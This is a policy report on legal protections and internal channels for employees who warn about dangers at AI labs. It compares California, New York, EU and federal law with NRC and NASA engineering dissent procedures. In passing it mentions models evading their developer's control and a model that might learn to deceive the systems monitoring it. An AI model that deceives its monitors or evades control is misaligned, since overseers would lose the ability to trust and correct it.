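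The law doesn't protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft did. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy had supported an early draft partly because it covered so many people. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, she complained that the final version covers "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

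A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

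The evaluator whose model helped with a pathogen in three of forty test conversations probably meets this test, since the outbreak would kill about 1,000 people. The company could still argue that the help fell short of expert level, or that it falls under SB 53's exception for publicly available information. It could also argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance per year is not "material", a word the law doesn't define. The evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so they should still be protected if they make an honest mistake.

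Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. A risk of exactly 50 deaths is too small to qualify. LawAI points out that hundreds of deaths caused by a model in separate incidents might not qualify either, and that a cyberattack a person directed the model to carry out would not qualify, whatever its size.

Covered employees may report these dangers outside the company to California's attorney general or any "federal authority". The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. Employees could also easily pick the wrong state office. SB 53 doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) as a protected recipient for an employee's warning about a catastrophic risk, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to that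 office.

The attorney general can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain it through a records request. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. It also found that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An accurate warning about a lawful but dangerous model could therefore reach the right official and have no effect.

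A report that the company has broken the law is more useful, and more people can make one. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. SB 53 created several new violations to report. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a lab's framework requires a particular test before release and a manager skips it, any employee can report that, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million per violation.

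Employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

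SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win such disputes. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a large lab.

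### New York's RAISE Act and the older law that protects staff

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state. It has no whistleblower protection, so New York staff rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which in one important respect protects them better than SB 53 protects Californians.

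Section 740 covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry. They can report a violation of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of likely deaths, and LawAI notes that a significant risk to even one person can be enough. A worker may report to a supervisor or a public body, including legislators and law enforcement agencies. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. The Board of Ethical Review expects a similar sequence of engineers. A worker who wins a retaliation claim can get their job back, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

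### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They may report internally or go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to tell them what it has done. They can go to the press if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

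The report must concern a breach of the Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious risks to public health and safety, so a researcher who thinks managers have ignored such a risk can often report it as a breach.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for sending it such reports, anonymously if desired. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, run its own tests on a model, and require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These powers make the AI Office the closest equivalent to a building department for AI. It still needs evidence and staff to use them in time, and it can't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally in California.

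The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, doesn't appear to have changed Article 87. It postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the rules for general-purpose models are separate. For now, a lab that neglects one of the postponed duties isn't breaking the law.

EU countries carry out the directive through their own laws, so its protection against dismissal mainly helps people who work there. Researchers in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but they probably can't use European law to get their jobs back. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the directive. British law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. However, Britain has no AI regulator to receive the report.

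### Sarbanes-Oxley and listed AI companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. It has long covered staff at Google and Meta, and it now covers Anthropic's staff because the company's shares trade on Nasdaq.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law's protection to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). An evaluator at an outside firm hired by a listed lab might therefore be protected.

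To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has committed fraud or broken a securities rule, and may report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and may go to federal court if the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

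Safety warnings don't always fit this framework. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected the claim of Christian Nielsen, a fire safety engineering manager at the design firm AECOM. He had complained that a colleague was letting fire safety drawings go out as approved without proper review. The court didn't think he could reasonably have believed this was shareholder fraud, partly because the matter was so minor for such a large company.

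A researcher at a publicly traded AI lab might do better, because investors care a lot about whether the lab's main model is safe to sell. An employee who reported that the company had told investors a model passed a test it had failed would have a good claim. The claim would be weak if the employee only thought the company was taking a reckless risk, especially if the company had already described that risk to investors.

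### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former AI employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties. Workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US attorney general or a member of Congress. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that would let outsiders steal an AI company's technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

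The phrase comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades, so its meaning is fairly settled. The main case concerned Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, whom the government dismissed after she told a newspaper that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. A federal appeals court asked how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. By that test, a model that helps with a pathogen and goes on sale next week looks like a specific danger, but a forecast that some future system will escape human control probably doesn't. Bullock and Arnold expect highly speculative fears not to qualify.

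Critics who support the bill have found several gaps in it:

- **The employer's response.** Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any measure as a defence.
- **Outside testers.** An evaluator who works for an independent testing organisation has a contract with that organisation and not with the lab, so the bill would probably not protect them. Sayidali and colleagues add that a lab can cut off unpaid academics and volunteer testers when they find something inconvenient.
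- **Equity.** The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in equity. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, and one recently held that stock options are not wages.
- **Visas.** Many researchers would lose the right to stay in the United States if their employer stopped sponsoring them, which the bill doesn't count as retaliation.

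The first gap is less clear-cut than the others. The "respond appropriately" condition resembles the Board of Ethical Review's view in Case 08-10, where it faulted an engineer for threatening to call a regulator while colleagues were still investigating. A company that has fixed a problem has some reason to expect staff not to report it as neglected. But an employee can't always see what the company has done, so it would be fairer to make the company prove its response was adequate.

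In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin wants the bill to also cover reports that a company broke its own safety protocols. California has partly done this by requiring the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. But the federal bill protects reports of lawbreaking only when they concern federal law, so it wouldn't cover an employee who reported only a breach of the California requirement.

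The bill has made little visible progress. In May 2025 the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, whose chair later received a letter of support from 22 groups (Office of Senator Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December, neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law. The defence bill is probably the better route for these protections, because Congress almost always passes it. Three other AI bills in the Senate had no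 timetable for a vote in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Whether a professional code protects an employee in court

Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. Most states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. If a professional code counted as public policy, an engineer fired for obeying clause II.1.a could sue.

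New Jersey's Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, in 1980. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed medical research at Ortho, opposed testing a diarrhoea medicine on people because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Ortho took her off the project and she resigned. She argued that the Hippocratic oath forbade her to continue the work.

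The court accepted that a code of ethics may sometimes express public policy, but not if it serves only the profession's own interests. Pierce still lost, because the majority saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion. Nobody was in immediate danger, since the Food and Drug Administration had not yet allowed human tests. The majority also feared chaos if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a research project continued. An AI company would make the same argument about a researcher who objected to training a model, though it would be weaker once the public was using the model.

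Later courts have mostly wanted something more official than a professional society's code. In 1982, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against an auditor who relied on the code of a private institute of auditors. In 2014, New Jersey's highest court rejected a nurse's claim based on the American Nurses Association's code, because that code set no standard for the employer's conduct. The NSPE and IEEE codes have the same weakness, since they bind engineers and not their employers.

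Employees have done better in court with rules that a government body adopted. In 1996 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed an accountant to rely on the state accountancy board's rules of professional conduct. By this reasoning, a fired PE could cite a licensing board's rule on what engineers must do when their judgment is overruled, an advantage unlicensed AI researchers lack.

Paul Lorenz, a mechanical engineer at Martin Marietta who worked on the space shuttle's external fuel tank, said the company had dismissed him for refusing to mislead NASA about the tank's materials. In 1992 the Colorado Supreme Court held that he could take this claim to a jury. It relied on the federal law against lying to a government agency, not on an engineering code. An AI evaluator dismissed for refusing to give a federal agency false test results could make a very similar argument.

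In 1992, New York's highest court accepted an argument close to the one IEEE had made for the BART engineers. It held that a law firm's agreement with one of its lawyers included an unwritten promise not to obstruct the profession's rules, so he could sue after being fired for insisting that the firm report a colleague's misconduct. But in 2003 the same court refused to extend this protection to a doctor employed by *The New York Times*, because her work was only partly the practice of medicine, whereas the lawyer and his firm were in the same profession. An AI lab would probably resemble the newspaper more than the law firm.

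California's courts are stricter about the source of the policy, which must be the constitution, a statute, or a regulation that carries out a statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an aircraft parts inspector said he had lost his job for complaining that defective parts were going to customers. The state's Supreme Court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations. Chatbots have no equivalent safety regulations, and a professional society's code would not be enough.

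### A serious danger below California's threshold

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests how a chatbot answers medical questions and finds that a planned update sometimes makes it say two medicines are safe to take together when the combination can kill. The researcher estimates that the update will cause about twenty deaths a year, in separate incidents, but managers decide to release it anyway. Clause II.1.a would require the researcher to report this to an outside authority, since lives are in danger and the managers have overruled the researcher.

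| Source of protection | Would it cover a report of this danger? |
|---|---|
| SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule | No. The deaths are too few and separate, and the model does none of the three listed things |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Only if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably, but only for someone who works in New York |
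| EU whistleblower rules | Probably not for a job in California, though the AI Office could read the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company is listed and misled investors about the problem |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passes it and the company's response was inadequate |
| Wrongful-dismissal law in California | Only if a statute or regulation sets out the policy at stake |

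The researcher's best chance of protection is section 1102.5, so the first step is to look for a law the company has broken, with the help of a personal lawyer. The company's advertising is a good place to start. If it promotes the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice while the company knows about these answers, the company may be breaking state and federal rules against deceptive advertising. The researcher could report that to California's attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, which can both act on it. The report should identify the advertising claim and the test results that contradict it, because a report that described only the danger might not qualify for protection.

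But the company may have made no such claims, and may tell every user that the chatbot makes mistakes and that they should ask a pharmacist. The researcher would then have trouble identifying any violation. The code would still require a report, but California law would probably let the company fire the researcher for making it.

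## How nuclear and space agencies handle engineers' dissent

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, when forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the company's booster rockets. On a conference call, Roger Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued that the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal the joints in time. The worst leak of hot gas past the O-rings had occurred on the coldest launch until then, at 53°F (12°C).

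NASA's booster managers challenged Thiokol's advice not to launch, and Thiokol asked for a break to confer in private. One senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

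The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The NASA managers who disputed the warning did not pass it on. They had no clear obligation to do so, and nobody outside the dispute had to review it. Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch did not mention that its engineers disagreed.

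Boisjoly gave the commission his internal memos, including one from July 1985 that warned of a possible loss of life. By his account, Thiokol then excluded him from redesigning the joint, and colleagues shunned him. He went on leave with post-traumatic stress and never returned to the job. His lawsuits against the company failed, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on ethics. Thiokol also took away McDonald's responsibilities, but restored them after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts.

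### Objecting to a draft at the nuclear regulator

The IEEE guidelines advise individual dissenters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, has rules that also bind the managers who receive a dissent. These rules cover the NRC's own staff, such as an inspector who thinks the agency is about to approve something unsafe.

The first procedure applies while a document is still a draft. Several employees have to agree to a safety evaluation or licence change before the NRC issues it. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who disagrees can decline and explain why on a form (NRC, 2020). The form stays with the draft, and everyone who reviews the package has to read it. If the document goes to the five-member Commission that heads the agency, the form goes too. NASA had no such step in 1986, when its top officials never learned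 that engineers had objected to launching Challenger.

Managers may not hold the objector responsible for delays and must adjust the schedule "to the extent possible" to deal with the objection. But the rules allow a manager to sign the document before the process has finished. The objector can make sure the signer has seen the argument but cannot prevent them from signing.

### The differing professional opinion, step by step

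Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion, a formal written dissent that the agency must review and answer. The NRC (2023) sets a target number of business days for each stage.

1. **Filing.** The employee normally talks to managers first, then submits a form that describes the agency's position, the employee's own view and the likely consequences if nothing changes. The employee can suggest people for the review panel. Someone who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file on their behalf, but the programme does not take anonymous submissions.
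2. **Screening.** A programme manager has 10 days to decide whether the dissent qualifies and can spend another 10 trying to settle it informally. If it seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, the programme manager alerts the Commission and the managers who can act on it.
3. **Panel.** The agency has 10 days to set up a panel, normally of three specialists, including one from the employee's list if there is one. The employee's supervisor and that supervisor's own boss may not chair it. As far as possible, the members should not have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and has 75 days to report.
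4. **Decision.** The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally decides, within 30 days, and must give written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
5. **Appeal.** The employee has 15 days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for offices that report directly to the Commission, to the Commission itself. The target for an answer is 77 days, and it is final. Contractors can file a dissent but cannot appeal.
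6. **Publication.** The employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with their name removed if they wish. Managers decide what to release. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years.

The NRC's panel is supposed to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. In Case 08-10, by contrast, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review counted Engineer A's lack of expertise in respirators against him. The NRC's approach makes more sense for an organisation that can check the claim itself, because a panel of specialists can find out whether a valve is in the wrong place without relying on the employee's credentials.

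The procedure has two weaknesses. A manager whose office took the disputed position usually decides the case, although appeals go to someone more senior. The process is also slow. The target for a first decision is 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal can bring the total to more than ten months. The agency can extend these targets, or act faster when a danger is urgent, but an ordinary dissent may not be resolved until after the event it concerns.

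An employee who files a dissent must still carry out the final decision but keeps the right to take a safety concern to Congress or to the inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency.

### How often dissent changes a decision

Some dissenters have won. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, described two cases in *Obstruction of Injustice*. At the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State, a panel agreed that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, another panel agreed with an employee that violations inspectors reported in 2017 did not break any federal requirement. The procedure can therefore correct decisions that are too strict as well as those that are too lenient.

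A third case shows how the choice of panel members can matter. Troy Pruett, an NRC official, objected when the agency let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run one reactor for up to 21 days, and later up to 62, with one of its emergency diesel generators out of service. These generators power the safety systems if the plant loses outside electricity. The panel that reviewed his objection split over whether the NRC should have given permission. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, one panel member came from Pruett's list and managers chose the other three, which guaranteed them a majority.

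Neither these cases nor the public files can give a reliable success rate. If a dissenter and a manager settle the matter early, the dissenter withdraws the submission and the file stays internal, so some of the quickest successes never become public. Other files stay closed because the dissenter or the agency prefers it. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compared dissent channels across the federal government and found few public cases in which one had led to change. It distinguished channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that investigate and resolve it. The NRC's channel is in the second, stronger group.

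Fear of using the procedures has been a persistent problem. In 2001 an NRC panel had to look for employees whose dissents had improved safety but had not been properly recognized. The current rules for both procedures respond partly to the inspector general's safety culture surveys and to a 2018 study of reprisal and its "chilling effect". The NRC uses that term for a reasonable belief that managers discourage or punish objections. Managers who retaliate can now face discipline, and they may not lower someone's performance rating for filing a dissent. The agency also wants figures on reprisal complaints to check whether these protections work. The problem evidently persists. One of the four sessions at a June 2025 workshop that included former commissioners dealt with improving these procedures, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture*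 (2025).

### Protection and reporting duties at nuclear plants

Different rules cover people who work for the plants and their suppliers. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plant owners, contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees for telling the NRC or their employer about possible violations of nuclear safety law. The regulation also protects employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, if they have told the employer what is wrong with it. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence.

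The regulation also bans agreements that would restrict or discourage an employee from giving the NRC safety information. OpenAI's former exit terms, which required the company's consent for such disclosures, would have broken this rule. The protection is tied to violations of law, as it is in California's section 1102.5. This matters less in the nuclear industry, where the rules are so detailed that an engineer who sees a serious danger can often find a rule the plant has broken.

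Another regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, requires companies that build, own or operate nuclear facilities, or supply their safety components, to report faults that could create a substantial safety hazard. A company normally has 60 days after discovering such a fault to evaluate it, and must then tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. Directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC can face personal fines.

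Part 21 puts the duty to report a fault to the NRC on executives, who are best placed to bear it. Under the NSPE's clause II.1.a, an overruled engineer has to choose an outside authority and risk their job by going to it. Under Part 21, the engineer's main task is to get the fault into the company's evaluation process, and an executive who then buries the result breaks the law. The engineer still depends on colleagues to evaluate the fault honestly, and so needs the right to call the NRC directly.

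Even this combination doesn't remove the fear of raising concerns. In October 2026 the NRC reported on the Palisades plant in Michigan, which its owner, Holtec, was preparing to restart. Most of the staff felt free to raise concerns, but employees in supply chain and quality assurance hesitated (*Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report*, 2026). Managers had missed earlier signs of the problem, and their response to it hadn't worked. The inspectors found no violations of safety rules and did not expect the problem to affect the restart. The hesitation in quality assurance is still worrying, because that department's job is to find faults. However, by interviewing staff and examining records, the NRC found the problem before an accident, and it then told the company to respond.

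### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

NASA's problem with handling engineers' dissent persisted after the *Challenger* disaster. During the launch of the shuttle *Columbia* in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted military images of the wing to check for damage, but mission managers did not pursue their requests. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote in a draft email that the refusal bordered on irresponsible, but he did not send it. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts.

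The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that the shuttle programme's managers had too much control over both the schedule and the safety requirements, so they could waive a requirement that threatened the schedule. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding from NASA headquarters, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and sole power to grant waivers.

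NASA adapted the idea and now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. Their representatives work alongside the programmes but report through a separate chain of command up to the Administrator, the head of NASA. One principle behind the arrangement, according to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, is that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work". When a technical authority gives a direction about one of its own requirements, programme managers must either accept it or ask for a review at a higher level, as NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains.

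NASA's dissent procedure, which it renamed "formal dissent" in 2020, is for disagreements that discussion hasn't settled. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual judges not to be in NASA's best interests and important enough to need a timely decision by higher management. An older training guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, listed remarks that do not qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

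Under NASA's rules, the two sides of a dispute first write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They present this to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical authority. Unsatisfied dissenters can go up another level, and eventually to the Administrator. When a decision puts people's lives at risk, the rules also require the consent of those who will take the risk, through their representatives and supervisors. Nobody told the *Challenger* crew about the engineers' warning, so they could not make that choice.

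NASA's handling of dissent had changed considerably by June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, heard their case and decided to launch. They did not take the matter further, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely. The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he accepted the risk knowing the objection and had to answer it.

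### Features the procedures share

| Feature | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Talking comes first | Normally required, with exceptions | Consultation before a formal dissent |
| Written case | A standard form | A joint statement of facts and positions |
| Review by people without a stake in the decision | Specialist panel | Technical authority separate from the programme |
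| Answer from a named decision-maker | Office or regional head, with written reasons | Managers at the next level up |
| Appeal to the top | Executive director or Commission | Administrator |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes, with possible discipline | Yes |
| Veto for the dissenter | No | No |

Managers probably accept these procedures because they don't give objectors a veto. An objector who could stop any project would be a problem for the organisation, whereas one who can only demand an answer takes up some of its time. Employees of both agencies can also still go to an inspector general or Congress. The procedures differ most on timing. The NRC sets deadlines in days, while NASA asks for a "timely" decision, which suits an organisation with a launch date but makes delays harder for the dissenter to challenge.

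### David Robinson's proposal to run AI labs like nuclear plants

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wants AI companies to learn from this kind of engineering. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In his resignation essay, he objected to the company's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

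Robinson wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster, Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests, Constantin noted.

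The main objection to Robinson's proposal is that nuclear plants have a regulator and settled standards. The NRC licenses each plant, keeps inspectors on site and can order a reactor to shut down. Engineers also have decades of experience with a few basic designs and know how pumps and valves fail, so they can work out how much safety a backup pump adds. Nobody can yet do that for the safeguards around an AI model, and several of them might fail together if the model learned to deceive the systems that monitor it.

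The objection applies to dissent procedures too. An NRC employee who files a differing professional opinion has to identify the established position they believe is wrong. A panel can then check both positions against the regulations and a large body of test data. If nobody has decided how reliable a safeguard must be, a panel may only be able to weigh one expert's opinion against another's.

Nuclear standards are less settled than the objection suggests, though. The NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under an executive order. In a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, along with the managers' responses. Recorded dissent may be most useful while standards are changing, because outsiders can see where the agency's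 experts disagree.

NASA is a closer comparison for AI companies than a nuclear plant is. It had no outside regulator approving its shuttle launches, and the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that flew only 135 times. The *Columbia* board nevertheless recommended that NASA learn from the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where managers had to be especially critical of a proposal if nobody objected to it. So an organisation can adopt nuclear safety practices without having a nuclear plant's regulator. But NASA is a public agency that answers to Congress, and it made these changes only after losing two crews.

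*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States should run a single government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The project would have a dissent channel to resolve disputes and a surrogate to keep the dissenter anonymous. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause, a power that neither the NRC's nor NASA's procedure gives dissenters.

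## Whether AI labs' reporting channels meet the engineering standard

Engineering codes don't describe what a good reporting channel looks like, because they bind engineers and not employers. But telling engineers to go to their employer first makes sense only if someone there will deal with the warning. The codes, and the cases in which nobody did, suggest six requirements for a company's channel:

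1. It should reach someone who understands the concern and can stop the work, because the officials who gave final approval for *Challenger* never learned that engineers had objected.
2. It should be independent of the manager who overruled the dissenter, because at Boilco the supervisor who overruled an engineer's tests was also the person who fired him.
3. It should produce a written answer with reasons, because a dissenter who hears only that someone is looking into the problem, as in Case 08-10, can't judge whether to go further.
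4. It should produce that answer before the decision takes effect, because a reply that arrives after a launch prevents less harm or none.
5. It should protect the person who reports, because few people will use a channel that may cost them their job.
6. It should leave outside reporting open, because clause II.1.a can oblige an engineer to warn an outside authority.

This test is demanding. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion process would often fail the fourth item, because its target for a first decision is 27 weeks.

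### What California requires inside the company

Besides limiting retaliation, California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to run a reasonable process through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the state of the investigation and what the company has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The company doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

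The quarterly rule matters because directors can't later say that nobody told them. But a report filed at the start of a quarter could take almost three months to reach the people who can overrule the chief executive, and the evaluator with ten working days before a launch might not get even the first monthly update in time. The company also chooses who investigates, and these duties don't stop it from choosing someone who backed the disputed decision. If the company takes no action, it doesn't have to explain why in its update on "actions taken".

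These duties help only covered employees, such as evaluators, and only with catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53. They would not help a researcher whose chatbot gives fatal advice about combining medicines.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) on 12 January. The policy applies to employees, contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the new policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

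OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. Before assigning the report, the company checks that the investigating team has no conflict of interest. In some cases, including retaliation complaints, it may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

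Safety concerns get a less formal process. OpenAI wants staff to discuss a concern with colleagues first, but lets them take it at any time to the Compliance team or to an anonymous line that the team manages. Compliance then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making or have made the decision with enough information. It can leave the decision where it is, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it and doesn't promise reasons.

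Asking Compliance's question would have caught the failure before *Challenger*. It would be less useful to the evaluator whose model helped with a pathogen in three of forty test conversations. If everyone up to the chief executive has seen those conversations and still wants to launch, Compliance can close the matter without anyone reconsidering whether that failure rate is acceptable, whereas a panel at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to reconsider it.

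Someone who reports a colleague's expenses fraud therefore gets firmer promises than someone who reports a dangerous model. The evaluator can sometimes get the firmer promises too, because OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. The stricter procedure would cover a report that a manager knowingly skipped a required test, but not a report that a manager ran the test and accepted a bad result.

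The board committee at the end of the safety route can require changes to a model and halt its release, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This is good evidence that directors can slow a launch, but not that a staff complaint has ever led them to. An employee who uses the formal route also has to rely on Compliance to pass the complaint on.

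OpenAI does best on outside reporting. Staff may go to a regulator, the police or a legislature without telling the company first, and OpenAI lists the California attorney general's hotline for reporting potentially catastrophic safety problems. Its old exit agreements allegedly required the company's consent for such reports.

### What the other labs have published

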